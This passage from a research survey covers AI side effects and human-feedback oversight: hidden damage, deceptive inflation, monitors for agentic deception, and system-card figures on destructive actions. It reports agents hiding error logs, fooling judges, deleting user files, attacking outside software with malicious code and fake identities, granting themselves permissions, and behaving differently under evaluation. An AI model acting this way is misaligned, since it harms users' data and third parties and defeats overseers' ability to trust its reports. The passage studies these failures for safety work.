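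The researchers tested this method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and needed less computing time. Its advantage over the other methods was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

Caution can also leave the robot with no permitted route, as when the rug covers the whole floor. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, designed an agent that asks as few questions as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping when side effects are unavoidable is unsuitable if users would accept some dirt to get the job done.

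The defaults differ less sharply in practice. Anand and Saisubramanian's agent asks about every cluster, and its classifier extends the answers to similar states, so the assumption of safety matters most where the agent has received no relevant answer. After a correction, the agent switches to the cautious default within that state and treats every action except the corrected one as harmful. Zhang and colleagues' agent can protect only the features in its model. If the model doesn't include the rug, the agent can't avoid dirtying it or ask about it.

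### Late and mistaken feedback

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the agent receives is immediate and accurate. Their experiments don't test this assumption. They used recordings of human players for Freeway, but elsewhere they simulated the person with a program that chose only among safe actions. They leave user studies to future work. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes the general point that simulations cannot show whether real users can turn a robot's request into useful guidance.

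People who supervise agents often react late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people take control of a simulated car when it made mistakes. Some failed to react in time, and others waited to see whether the car would recover. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers used a simulated expert to correct a humanoid robot. With equal amounts of data, the robot earned an average reward of 4,165 after training with early corrections, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

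These experiments concerned driving and walking, but late corrections can also mislabel side effects. If a person intervenes one step too late, an agent that treats uninterrupted actions as acceptable will record breaking the vase as harmless and its next action as the mistake. In the highway simulation, agents trained with a method that rewarded behavior well before an intervention crashed or otherwise failed in every run. Ordinary imitation of the corrections failed in 85% of runs. Zhu and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 34% by asking people afterwards how late they had been, on a four-level scale, and using the answers to learn which actions to avoid.

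The effect of inaccurate feedback depends on its form. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six forms of feedback with increasing amounts of random error. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons diverged from the true reward more than those learned from descriptions, in which the person scores a group of similar situations. However, a closer match to the true reward did not reliably produce a better agent, and moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved performance. Combining all six forms did as well as the best single form for one simulated robot but no better than average for another, so combining forms does not reliably compensate for errors.

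Metz and colleagues note that real feedback may contain biases that the random errors they simulate don't reproduce. Random errors tend to cancel out as answers accumulate, but a supervisor who never regards tracks on a rug as damage makes the same error every time, so asking her more questions only makes the agent more certain that the rug doesn't matter.

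## Side effects the human judge does not see

An unobserved side effect is one that occurs during training but that the judge does not see or recognize. For example, even a supervisor who minds tracks on a rug can't teach a robot to avoid them if she never enters the room where the rug is.

### Why judges miss damage

Judges usually work from a video or a log, and some damage doesn't appear in it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgments of flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, which looked the same to the judges. That was a failure at the task, but the judges would also have missed a vase that the hand knocked over behind the object.

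Other damage appears only after the judge has given feedback. Leike and colleagues give the example of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take far longer to appear than anyone can wait to give feedback.

A judge can also miss a harm when all the evidence is in front of her. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people overlooked security vulnerabilities that a coding assistant had introduced. In another, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.

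Finally, side effects may harm people who are not asked for feedback. A software team may welcome an edit to a shared file without knowing that it breaks another team's service. Leike and colleagues leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow, but developers who use human feedback still have to choose the judges. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about half of its judges were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were between 25 and 34 years old.

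These causes need different remedies. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, but it wouldn't help a judge who can't recognize a security hole. Waiting longer won't reveal the broken service unless somebody asks the other team.

### How hidden damage shrinks the penalty

When judges chose the intact vase in 90% of pairs, the reward model learned a penalty of 2.2 points for breaking it, and each step saved was worth 0.5 points. Suppose now that the breakage is visible in only 20% of the pairs. Judges still choose the intact clip 90% of the time when they can see the difference, and they choose at random when they can't:

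0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

R(intact) − R(broken) = ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

The agent will now break the vase to save one step, although most judges would object if they saw it happen. Collecting more comparisons only brings the observed share closer to 58%, and reward models trained on the same choices would probably all learn the same small penalty.

The choices also don't show why the penalty is small. If the breakage were visible in half of the pairs, the penalty would be 0.85, the same as if every judge saw it and half ignored it.

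The 0.32 figure assumes that the reward model's input includes every breakage but not whether the judge could see it, so the model averages over both cases. If the input is the same video that the judge watched, the model learns a penalty of 2.2 for visible breakage and none for hidden breakage. An agent that has to break one of two vases will then walk up to four extra steps to break the one off camera. Adding information to the input doesn't necessarily help, because a model that receives the vase's state and the camera's position still fits the judges' choices best by penalizing only visible breakage.

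### Behavior that only looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. The agent knows the full state of the world, while the judge receives only observations. From these she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events that might have produced them. The return G is the total intended reward, and she compares clips by the return she expects under B. Her choices follow the comparison formula used before, with expected returns in place of actual ones.

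Ordinary preference learning assumes that the judge saw everything. If a given course of events always produces the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns the following function, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is what actually happened, O(s) is what the judge observed, and the sum is over every course of events s′ she considers possible. The function assigns each run the return the judge would estimate from what she saw, and the agent learns to maximize that estimate.

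Suppose the judge thinks the robot has a 10% chance of breaking a vase each time it leaves the camera's view. She deducts 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 points for each such trip, whether or not a vase breaks. A shortcut out of view that saves one step and breaks the vase scores 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28, so the robot takes it. Under the intended reward, the shortcut scores 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7.

A more suspicious judge creates a different problem. If she puts the chance at 50%, the robot loses 1.1 points for every trip out of view, even a harmless one. It then stays on camera and gives up a safe shortcut that would have saved two steps, worth 1 point.

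Lang and colleagues call the first behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both using the judge's average overestimate of a policy's runs, which counts only the runs she rates too highly, and her average underestimate, which counts only the runs she rates too low. Relative to another policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if the judge overestimates it more and it looks better to her. It shows overjustification, again relative to another policy, if she underestimates it less but its intended return is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

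They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever learning leads to the wrong policy, again assuming that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the learned policy looks better to the judge than the best policy but has a lower intended return. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is must then be larger for the learned policy. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the learned policy must have a higher average overestimate or a lower average underestimate than the best policy. The first case meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and the second meets that of overjustification.

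Lang and colleagues give two examples of an agent that installs software while a judge reads its log. In the first, the agent can discard error messages. A judge who seldom suspects this prefers a log with no message to one with an error, so the agent learns to hide failed installations. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the judge dislikes. If she distrusts a log with no message, the agent learns to produce the long log anyway. In simulations, the agent changed its behavior at the point the theory predicted in every case for the first example and in all but four for the second.

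The proof covers any loss of intended reward that the judge can't observe, which includes side effects such as a broken vase as well as task failures such as a failed installation. It also assumes, in the judge's favor, that the agent can affect her observations only by changing the world. Language-model agents often have a more direct way to look good, because they write the reports people use to judge them.

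### When the intended reward can be recovered

A learning algorithm can do better by accounting for what the judge could see. In the vase example, it could discard the 80% of pairs in which the breakage was hidden. Judges choose the intact clip in 90% of the remaining pairs, which restores the penalty of 2.2. If the reward model treats a broken vase the same way wherever the camera points, the penalty also applies when the breakage is out of view.

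This correction fails if the judge never sees the vase. Suppose the vase is always off camera and she believes it broke in half of all runs. A reward of 0 for the intact vase and −2.2 for the broken one averages −1.1, as does a reward of −12.2 for the intact vase and +10 for the broken one. The judge would make the same choices under either reward, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them, and an agent trained on the second would break the vase on purpose.

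Lang and colleagues describe exactly how much uncertainty of this kind remains when the algorithm knows the judge's beliefs. The return functions that fit all her choices are those of the form

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every set of observations she could receive, so that she would never notice the change. It must also be possible to produce G′ by adding up rewards for individual states. In the paper's notation, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. If only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the judge's choices determine the intended return up to a constant, and a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

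In the installation example, success looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so her choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, and the ambiguity remains. In the logging example, however, the only change to the return that wouldn't affect her choices can't come from adding up rewards for states, so her choices are enough to recover the intended return.

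Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated judge, using two settings for each. Ordinary preference learning missed the best policy in all four tests. An algorithm that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three, but in the other it still hid the errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successes also involved some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

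When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the algorithm's model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what judges expect about the features that matter to the reward, which would again require someone to identify those features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later gives a guarantee that requires the assumed model of the judge's beliefs to cover her actual beliefs. Ordinary preference learning doesn't meet this condition when the judge misses something, so it again learns G_obs.

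### Assistants for the judge

A designer can also help the judge notice more, rather than model what she misses. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which people first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. This agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. An assistant might summarize large amounts of data, supply background information or do part of the evaluation. For example, a person judging a novel-writing agent could use assistants that summarize the plot and check the grammar.

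To help the judge notice side effects, an assistant could list every object that moved or every file that changed. This is easier than listing every possible harm in advance, because the assistant doesn't have to know which changes are bad. The judge still has to decide that, and a list of ten thousand changed files may not help her much.

Dividing the evaluation also brings back the problem of omissions. Leike and colleagues warn that the division must be exhaustive, because a new agent may arbitrarily change any aspect that nobody assesses. If one assistant checks only delivery times and another checks only the box, neither will notice a broken vase. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for missing aspects. They leave open whether early assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink as the process continues.

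Evidence suggests that an assistant's mistakes can spread to the judge. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone, while others saw three candidate answers with reasons or worked through a question that a model had already divided into parts and mostly answered.

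Without help, groups of three people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that the model behind the candidate answers got wrong. With the candidate answers, they correctly answered 20.6%. The corresponding drop for divided questions was from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided questions.

Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the decline. They also didn't test assistants trained through recursive reward modeling. But the pattern matters for side effects, because a judge is most useful when the assistant has overlooked the damage, and those are the cases in which people with help did worse. On questions that the models answered correctly, help did raise accuracy, by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points.

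An assistant can also be trained to expose the agent's deception. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that reads everything the agent did, including steps that the ordinary evaluation ignores. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims. The monitor gains points for exposing real deception and loses them for a false accusation or a missed case, while the agent is penalized for every confirmed accusation.

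The proof requires the expected penalty to exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. If hidden breakage saves three steps, worth 1.5 points, a penalty just above 1.5 is enough when the monitor catches every case, but the penalty must exceed 3 when the monitor catches only half. In tests with small language models, the method improved on the best alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 39.8% in a shopping task, and the gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. These tests measured deception, not damage to the surroundings. A monitor can find a command buried in a long log, but it cannot detect damage that was never recorded, such as a vase broken where there was no sensor.

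### Judging after the consequences are known

When harm appears late, the judge can wait before giving feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a version of this idea with chatbots that give shopping advice. The chatbot has information about the features of three products, and the customer has to ask for it. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a resolution it lacks. With hindsight feedback, the judge sees whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before giving a rating.

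To avoid exposing real customers to bad purchases, Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes and used a language model as the judge during training. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

Two hundred people then used the trained chatbots. True utility in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

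| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who rated the chatbots immediately gave them nearly the same ratings, so a reward model trained on those ratings would have given the honest one almost no extra reward. Ratings made after the outcome differed greatly, which supports the view that ordinary feedback misses delayed harm and that later judgments can capture it.

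The harm in this study fell on the customer, who knew what she needed and had every reason to care about it. The simulation also had to cover only a few outcomes. It would show a vase falling off a conveyor belt two steps later only if its builders had included both the vase and the belt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. A designer could instead wait for the real outcome, but that would slow training and allow the harm to happen.

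### Reporting damage to people outside the task

A better view or a longer wait does not help if the people harmed have no say. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied this case in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, using two language-model agents that work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Each agent may edit only the files it owns. If it needs a change to the other agent's file, it has to ask a reviewer, who has stopped responding. The file's owner often makes the change anyway, which the researchers call a favor.

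Sometimes one agent does another a favor that breaks a service belonging to an absent team. In one task, an agent needed codes ten characters long, and the other agent changed a shared function from eight characters to ten for everyone who used it. A safe edit would have added an optional length and kept eight as the default. Both edits solve the task, and the tests the agents can run still pass after the harmful one. If the agent that needed the change were the judge, it would have no reason to prefer the safe edit.

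The researchers then tried telling the agents about the damage. They gave one model, GPT-6-Luna, 20 series of ten tasks in each condition. In every task, the obvious edit was harmful, but a safe one existed. "Raw" feedback listed the other teams' failed tests, the files responsible and who had changed them. "Causal" feedback also identified the line or item that caused the failure. In another condition, the agents lost points for every failed test and received a record of their losses. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

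| Condition | Favors in 200 tasks | Harmful favors | Harmful share of favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 155 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 20.7% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% |

The percentages are shares of completed favors, not of all tasks. Feedback increased the total number of favors but reduced the number of harmful ones, so the improvement is not just an effect of the larger total. The penalty prevented about as much harm as causal feedback, but the agents that needed a change succeeded in only 70.5% of tasks with the penalty, compared with 83.5% with causal feedback. The difference between raw and causal feedback is small enough to be due to chance. The effect may also vary between models, since the harmful share ranged from 0% to 75.2% across models in the main experiment, which had no feedback about harm.

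The agents receive the feedback as text before each new task in a series, and it is not used to train a reward model. The experiment therefore shows that agents often choose a safer edit once they learn what an earlier one broke, but not that a learned reward would penalize such damage. A designer could use the same reports to label behavior for training, but the reports cover only what the absent teams' tests check. Someone still has to write down what each service must do, though that person may no longer be the agent's designer.

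## Side effects that never occurred in training

An agent can learn from a failed test or a supervisor's verdict about damage that has already happened. A novel side effect is a harm of a kind that never occurred in the behavior people judged. Suppose a robot learns its reward in rooms with vases and then moves to a house with an aquarium. No judge has compared a clip in which an aquarium breaks with one in which it survives, so even judges who saw everything and weighed it perfectly have given the robot no information about aquariums. A designer who writes the reward by hand leaves the same gap if the agent later meets something absent from the environment she had in mind.

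### Why comparisons leave the penalty open

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the predicted choice between clips A and B depends only on how their features differ. During training, the algorithm changes the weight of feature k in proportion to

Σ (y − p)(φₖ(A) − φₖ(B))

The sum covers all compared pairs, y is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if she chose B, and p is the model's predicted chance of A. If feature k records whether an aquarium broke, and none ever did, the second bracket is zero for every pair, so the judgments never change the weight. A weight of −50 fits them as well as 0 or +50. More comparisons from the same rooms would only add zeros to the sum.

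Because the training data don't determine the weight on breaking an aquarium, it depends on technical settings chosen without aquariums in mind. The weight keeps its initial value, which may be zero or a small random number, possibly a positive one. Many systems also use regularization, which pulls weights toward zero unless the data require otherwise, and here they don't. If the weight is zero and each step saved is worth 0.5 points, the robot breaks the aquarium to save one step, just as it would under a written reward that omitted aquariums.

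The result changes if the features put aquariums and vases in the same group. Suppose that the model has one feature for a broken vase and another for any broken object. In training, only vases broke, so the two features always had the same value, and the judgments fix only the sum of their weights, at −2.2. Each of these reward models predicts every judgment equally well:

| Weight on "vase broken" | Weight on "any object broken" | Penalty for a vase | Penalty for an aquarium |
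|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| −1.1 | −1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A common form of regularization favors the smallest sum of squared weights, which here means splitting the penalty evenly. The robot would then break an aquarium to save three steps, but would break a vase only to save five. The penalty now covers damage that nobody judged, but its size comes from a mathematical convenience rather than anyone's opinion of how bad that damage is.

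A neural network builds its own features from images or text, so it is hard to tell in advance whether it has grouped aquariums with vases. Leike and colleagues point out that modern networks typically use piecewise linear components. Far from the training data, their outputs continue along a straight line, toward plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. If judges only saw robots moving at up to 1 meter per second and preferred the faster ones, a network might learn to add 0.5 points for each extra 0.1 meters per second. If it continued that line, a robot running through a living room at 3 meters per second would score 10 points more than one moving at 1, enough to offset the penalty for four broken vases.

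A network's design can also help a learned penalty generalize. Convolutional networks treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in an image, so a penalty learned from breaking a vase on the left side of a room should also apply on the right. It is much less clear what design would extend the penalty from vases to aquariums without also extending it to breaking eggs for an omelette.

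### A vase off the usual path

Other ways of learning what people want run into the same limit. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer preferences from the state in which a person left a room. They assume that this person, Alice, acted there for some time before the robot arrived and usually chose the better action. For each possible set of reward weights θ, their method computes how likely the present state s₀ would be:

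p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum covers every course of behavior τ that ends in s₀. The method chooses the weights that make s₀ most likely and adds the resulting reward to the specified reward.

In one test room, a vase is still intact even though it stands where Alice could easily have walked into it. The method infers a penalty for breaking vases, so the robot walks around it, even though its specified reward is only for reaching the door. In another room, the vase is far from any sensible route to Alice's goal but directly on the robot's route. The method infers almost no penalty for breaking it, so the robot breaks it.

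Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that Alice cares about vases, that she never breaks one if she does, and that she breaks the vase in the first room half the time if she doesn't. If that vase is intact, the chance that she cares rises to 67%. In the second room, she would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared, so the chance stays at 50%.

Observed behavior is therefore evidence about a harm only if it could have caused that harm. This requirement is weaker than the one for comparisons, because Alice only needs to have had the opportunity to break something. Shah and colleagues note that the failure occurs only when the method is given Alice's starting point. If it instead accounts for every possible starting point, some of them put the vase in her way, and its survival becomes informative again.

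### Can an agent learn to avoid damage in general?

A person who has learned not to break vases doesn't need to be taught separately not to break aquariums. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can learn to avoid side effects this generally from feedback. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how well human oversight can teach this. They expect it to depend on how varied the supervised settings are and how well the agent generalizes from them, both of which are hard to quantify. They think a built-in penalty for impact would be more robust.

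Leike and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that agents capable of a broad range of real tasks may already have learned concepts close to people's intentions, such as fairness and cooperation. Feedback would then only have to connect the reward to a concept the agent already has. They also consider existing prose and video a source of information about human intentions. They estimate that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost roughly $50 million.

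Leike and colleagues concede much of the difficulty, however. A reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, while machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only about inputs like those in their training data. They don't know what a principled solution would be. In the meantime, they suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person, or widening the training data until it covers every relevant case, though someone would still have to know which cases are relevant.

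The two groups agree that success depends on varied data and correct generalization, but they disagree about how likely success is, and neither paper tests this. The impact penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested worked in small grids, but the exact version of their preferred measure compares all pairs of states, which is not feasible in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues found that a built-in penalty can also block actions that people want. Two impact penalties kept the robot from breaking the distant vase, which it broke under their own method. But in another test, a toy train would stop unless the robot gave it a new battery, and the robot's reward did not include the train. Both penalties counted using the battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. With Shah and colleagues' method, the robot inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice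 wanted the train to run, so it supplied the new battery.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a built-in penalty could reduce the amount of human input an agent needs, and that human feedback could determine how much weight the penalty gives each state. A general penalty would give the aquarium some protection before anyone had given feedback about it, and later feedback could correct the penalty where it blocked something useful.

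### Correction after the first accident

Designers can reduce the problem by collecting feedback online, so that the reward model keeps training while the agent does. When the robot first breaks an aquarium, people can compare a clip of the breakage with one in which the aquarium stays intact, and training then starts to change the weight on that feature. Leike and colleagues add that online feedback adapts the reward model to the situations the agent reaches, which matter most for its behavior.

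The correction comes after at least one accident, and often after several. If judges see one clip in a hundred, chosen at random, the robot will break a hundred aquariums on average before a judge sees it happen. In a simulation, this does no harm, because the designer can start again. Leike and colleagues point out that some real outcomes are too harmful to allow even once, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. An agent has to learn about these outcomes without causing them.

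They suggest several ways to get feedback in advance. An agent that can predict the results of its actions could show a person what it expects to happen and ask for a judgment. The person could also warn the agent about likely pitfalls. Predicted videos of unfamiliar situations may miss important details or be incomprehensible, so descriptions in ordinary language may work better. But these methods can't prevent a side effect, such as a broken aquarium, that the agent doesn't predict and the person hasn't thought of.

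A designer can also block dangerous actions outright. Leike and colleagues argue that this can be more effective than a large penalty, which an agent may be able to offset with larger rewards later. But the designer then has to know which actions are dangerous, and this may be hard to tell from the action itself.

Developers have also corrected language-model agents after harm in real use. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, collects user reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One user said it had deleted nearly every file on his computer during a cleanup task. Another lost a production database after the model started destructive tests he had not requested. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), OpenAI's engineering lead then announced new instructions for the model, more safeguards, and steps to guide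 more users toward safer permission settings. He described such incidents as extremely rare, and the user reports don't show how often they happen.

File deletion was a known kind of harm, though. Vaughan notes that OpenAI's June 2026 documentation for the model had already classified unauthorized destructive actions as severe misalignment. Developers of language-model agents know about many harms that their models still cause, so these agents provide a different test of the dispute.

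### Damage by language-model agents

A language model is trained on text about aquariums, and about what happens when one breaks, before anyone rates its behavior. If feedback only has to connect the reward to concepts the model already has, language-model agents should handle new kinds of damage better than a robot trained on clips of a few rooms.

An early case suggests that this knowledge may not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) addresses a coding model's tendency to destroy data. OpenAI had observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. To correct this, it added a simulated user to reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for not undoing them. OpenAI also added instructions to its coding tool so that the model would clarify such conflicts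 before continuing.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the problem arose. Perhaps a model that trains alone rarely encounters another person's changes, so it isn't rewarded for preserving them. If so, undoing those changes was a novel side effect, even though the model had been trained on text about teamwork. The remedy was to make the situation occur in training, which OpenAI could do only after noticing the problem.

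Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a broader approach. OpenAI trained Astra on many varied examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its document on intended model behavior, and on what common sense requires of an agent. The stated aim was judgment that generalizes to new situations. OpenAI also trained the model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which specifies when to ask the user for approval.

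OpenAI tested Astra and earlier models on workplace tasks involving email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks invited mistakes through ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, but each had a safe solution. The table gives the rates of several unintended outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with confirmation policy | Astra with confirmation policy |
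|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Some category rates exceed the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI counted each category only on tasks where it could occur. A measured rate of 0.0% does not rule out rare accidents. For example, zero cases in 500 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

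Astra clearly did better than Sol on these tasks, but OpenAI changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The tests also count harms OpenAI had already identified, so they can show whether a model avoids unwanted deletions and purchases in new settings, but they provide little information about kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

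OpenAI has also published an evaluation of unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, in which Astra caused them 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 caused them about 57% less often than Sol. The results need independent confirmation because OpenAI was comparing its own product with a rival's.

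OpenAI estimated how Astra would behave in ordinary use by taking 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removing the last turn of each conversation, and having Astra and Sol each write a new one. A language model simulated the results of their commands, and an automated monitor graded the severity of their behavior. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at this level or higher, about one per 1,600 tasks, and gave Sol 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The category also includes other misconduct, such as uploading sensitive data, so the counts don't measure side effects alone.

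Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This makes it less likely that suspicion explains the improvement, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

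Two further tests are more relevant to the dispute because they examine whether restraint extends to unfamiliar situations. In the first, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and placed a second copy of the answer in a service outside the assigned target. During training, OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, but it had built no exercises aimed at this test. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the outside service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

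The UK AI Security Institute ran the second test, which also used difficult hacking exercises, in a fully simulated environment where an internet connection appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included writing malicious code and creating fake identities to win the developers' trust. The same agent therefore left outside systems alone in one unfamiliar exercise and attacked them in another. Both tests concern deliberate attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about accidental damage.

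*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging agents by both the final result and what they do during a run, including how often they violate constraints. OpenAI's workplace results give the rates of unintended outcomes but not the share of tasks completed, so they don't show whether Astra avoided some of the harm by doing less.

### Knowing that an action is harmful

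An agent may delete a folder without knowing that anyone needs it, or it may know that someone does and delete it anyway. More examples of harm could help in the first case, but in the second the agent already knows what they would teach it.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to separate such cases. They divide an agent's errors into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. Applied to the deleted folder, their scheme suggests these explanations:

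| Error | What went wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent never saw that the folder held the only copy | Checking for backups before deleting |
| Understanding | It saw this but did not recognize the loss as harmful, or misread the request | Feedback on similar losses, or a question to the user |
| Decision | It recognized the harm but gave finishing the task more weight | A larger penalty, or a rule against deleting without approval |
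| Execution | It meant to delete another folder and entered the wrong path | A restriction on which files it can reach |

Of these, failing to recognize a loss as harmful is most like the missing weight for the aquarium. One can seldom tell from the result alone which error occurred. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended system changes and left the machine unusable. To find the cause of such an incident, they recommend keeping information about the tools the agent used and activity logs, which may include its written reasoning. OpenAI described the Sol deletions as an honest mistake, which would fit an error of observation or execution but doesn't establish either.

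The confirmation policy results suggest that missing knowledge was not Sol's main problem in the workplace tests. With the policy in its instructions, Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%. The instructions didn't change the model, so Sol must already have been able to recognize most of these actions and stop before taking them. However, the policy identifies some actions that need approval, such as purchases, so it works partly like a list of side effects.

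OpenAI attributes its coding agents' misaligned behavior mostly to eagerness to finish the task and to the assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. This is the same permissive default for unlabeled actions, and it persists even though the agents were probably trained on a great deal of text about why people dislike losing their data. In one simulated task, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the corrections. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, source-control and task systems without asking.

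The UK institute found a similar effect when it changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. Astra then attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499. In a subset of runs likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered the limits of its assignment but often exceeded them. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have expected no real harm. The institute was still investigating how much this influenced Astra's behavior.

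A reward model for such an agent may need less information about what people value than a robot's does, but it still has to make the agent act on what the agent knows. Explicit prohibitions are effective, but someone has to write them. If the agent asks before any consequential action, people have fewer prohibitions to write, because the agent can use its own knowledge to decide which actions are consequential.

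Restricting the agent's access can limit the damage from any of these errors. By default, OpenAI's coding agent runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits file edits to the current workspace. Every deletion in Vaughan's account occurred after a user had given the agent full access without the sandbox. An agent inside the sandbox can still overwrite the only copy of a file in its workspace.

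## Inverse reward design: the specified reward as evidence

A reward model trained on human judgments has to assign some weight to a broken aquarium even if nobody ever judged one, and the robot then acts on that weight as if people had chosen it. In inverse reward design, the agent instead assigns a probability to each reward the designer might have intended, given the one they wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the idea with an engineer, Alice, who is building a mobile robot. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. The robot does what she wants in this training environment. Later it comes to a patch of lava, which she never considered. If it optimizes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

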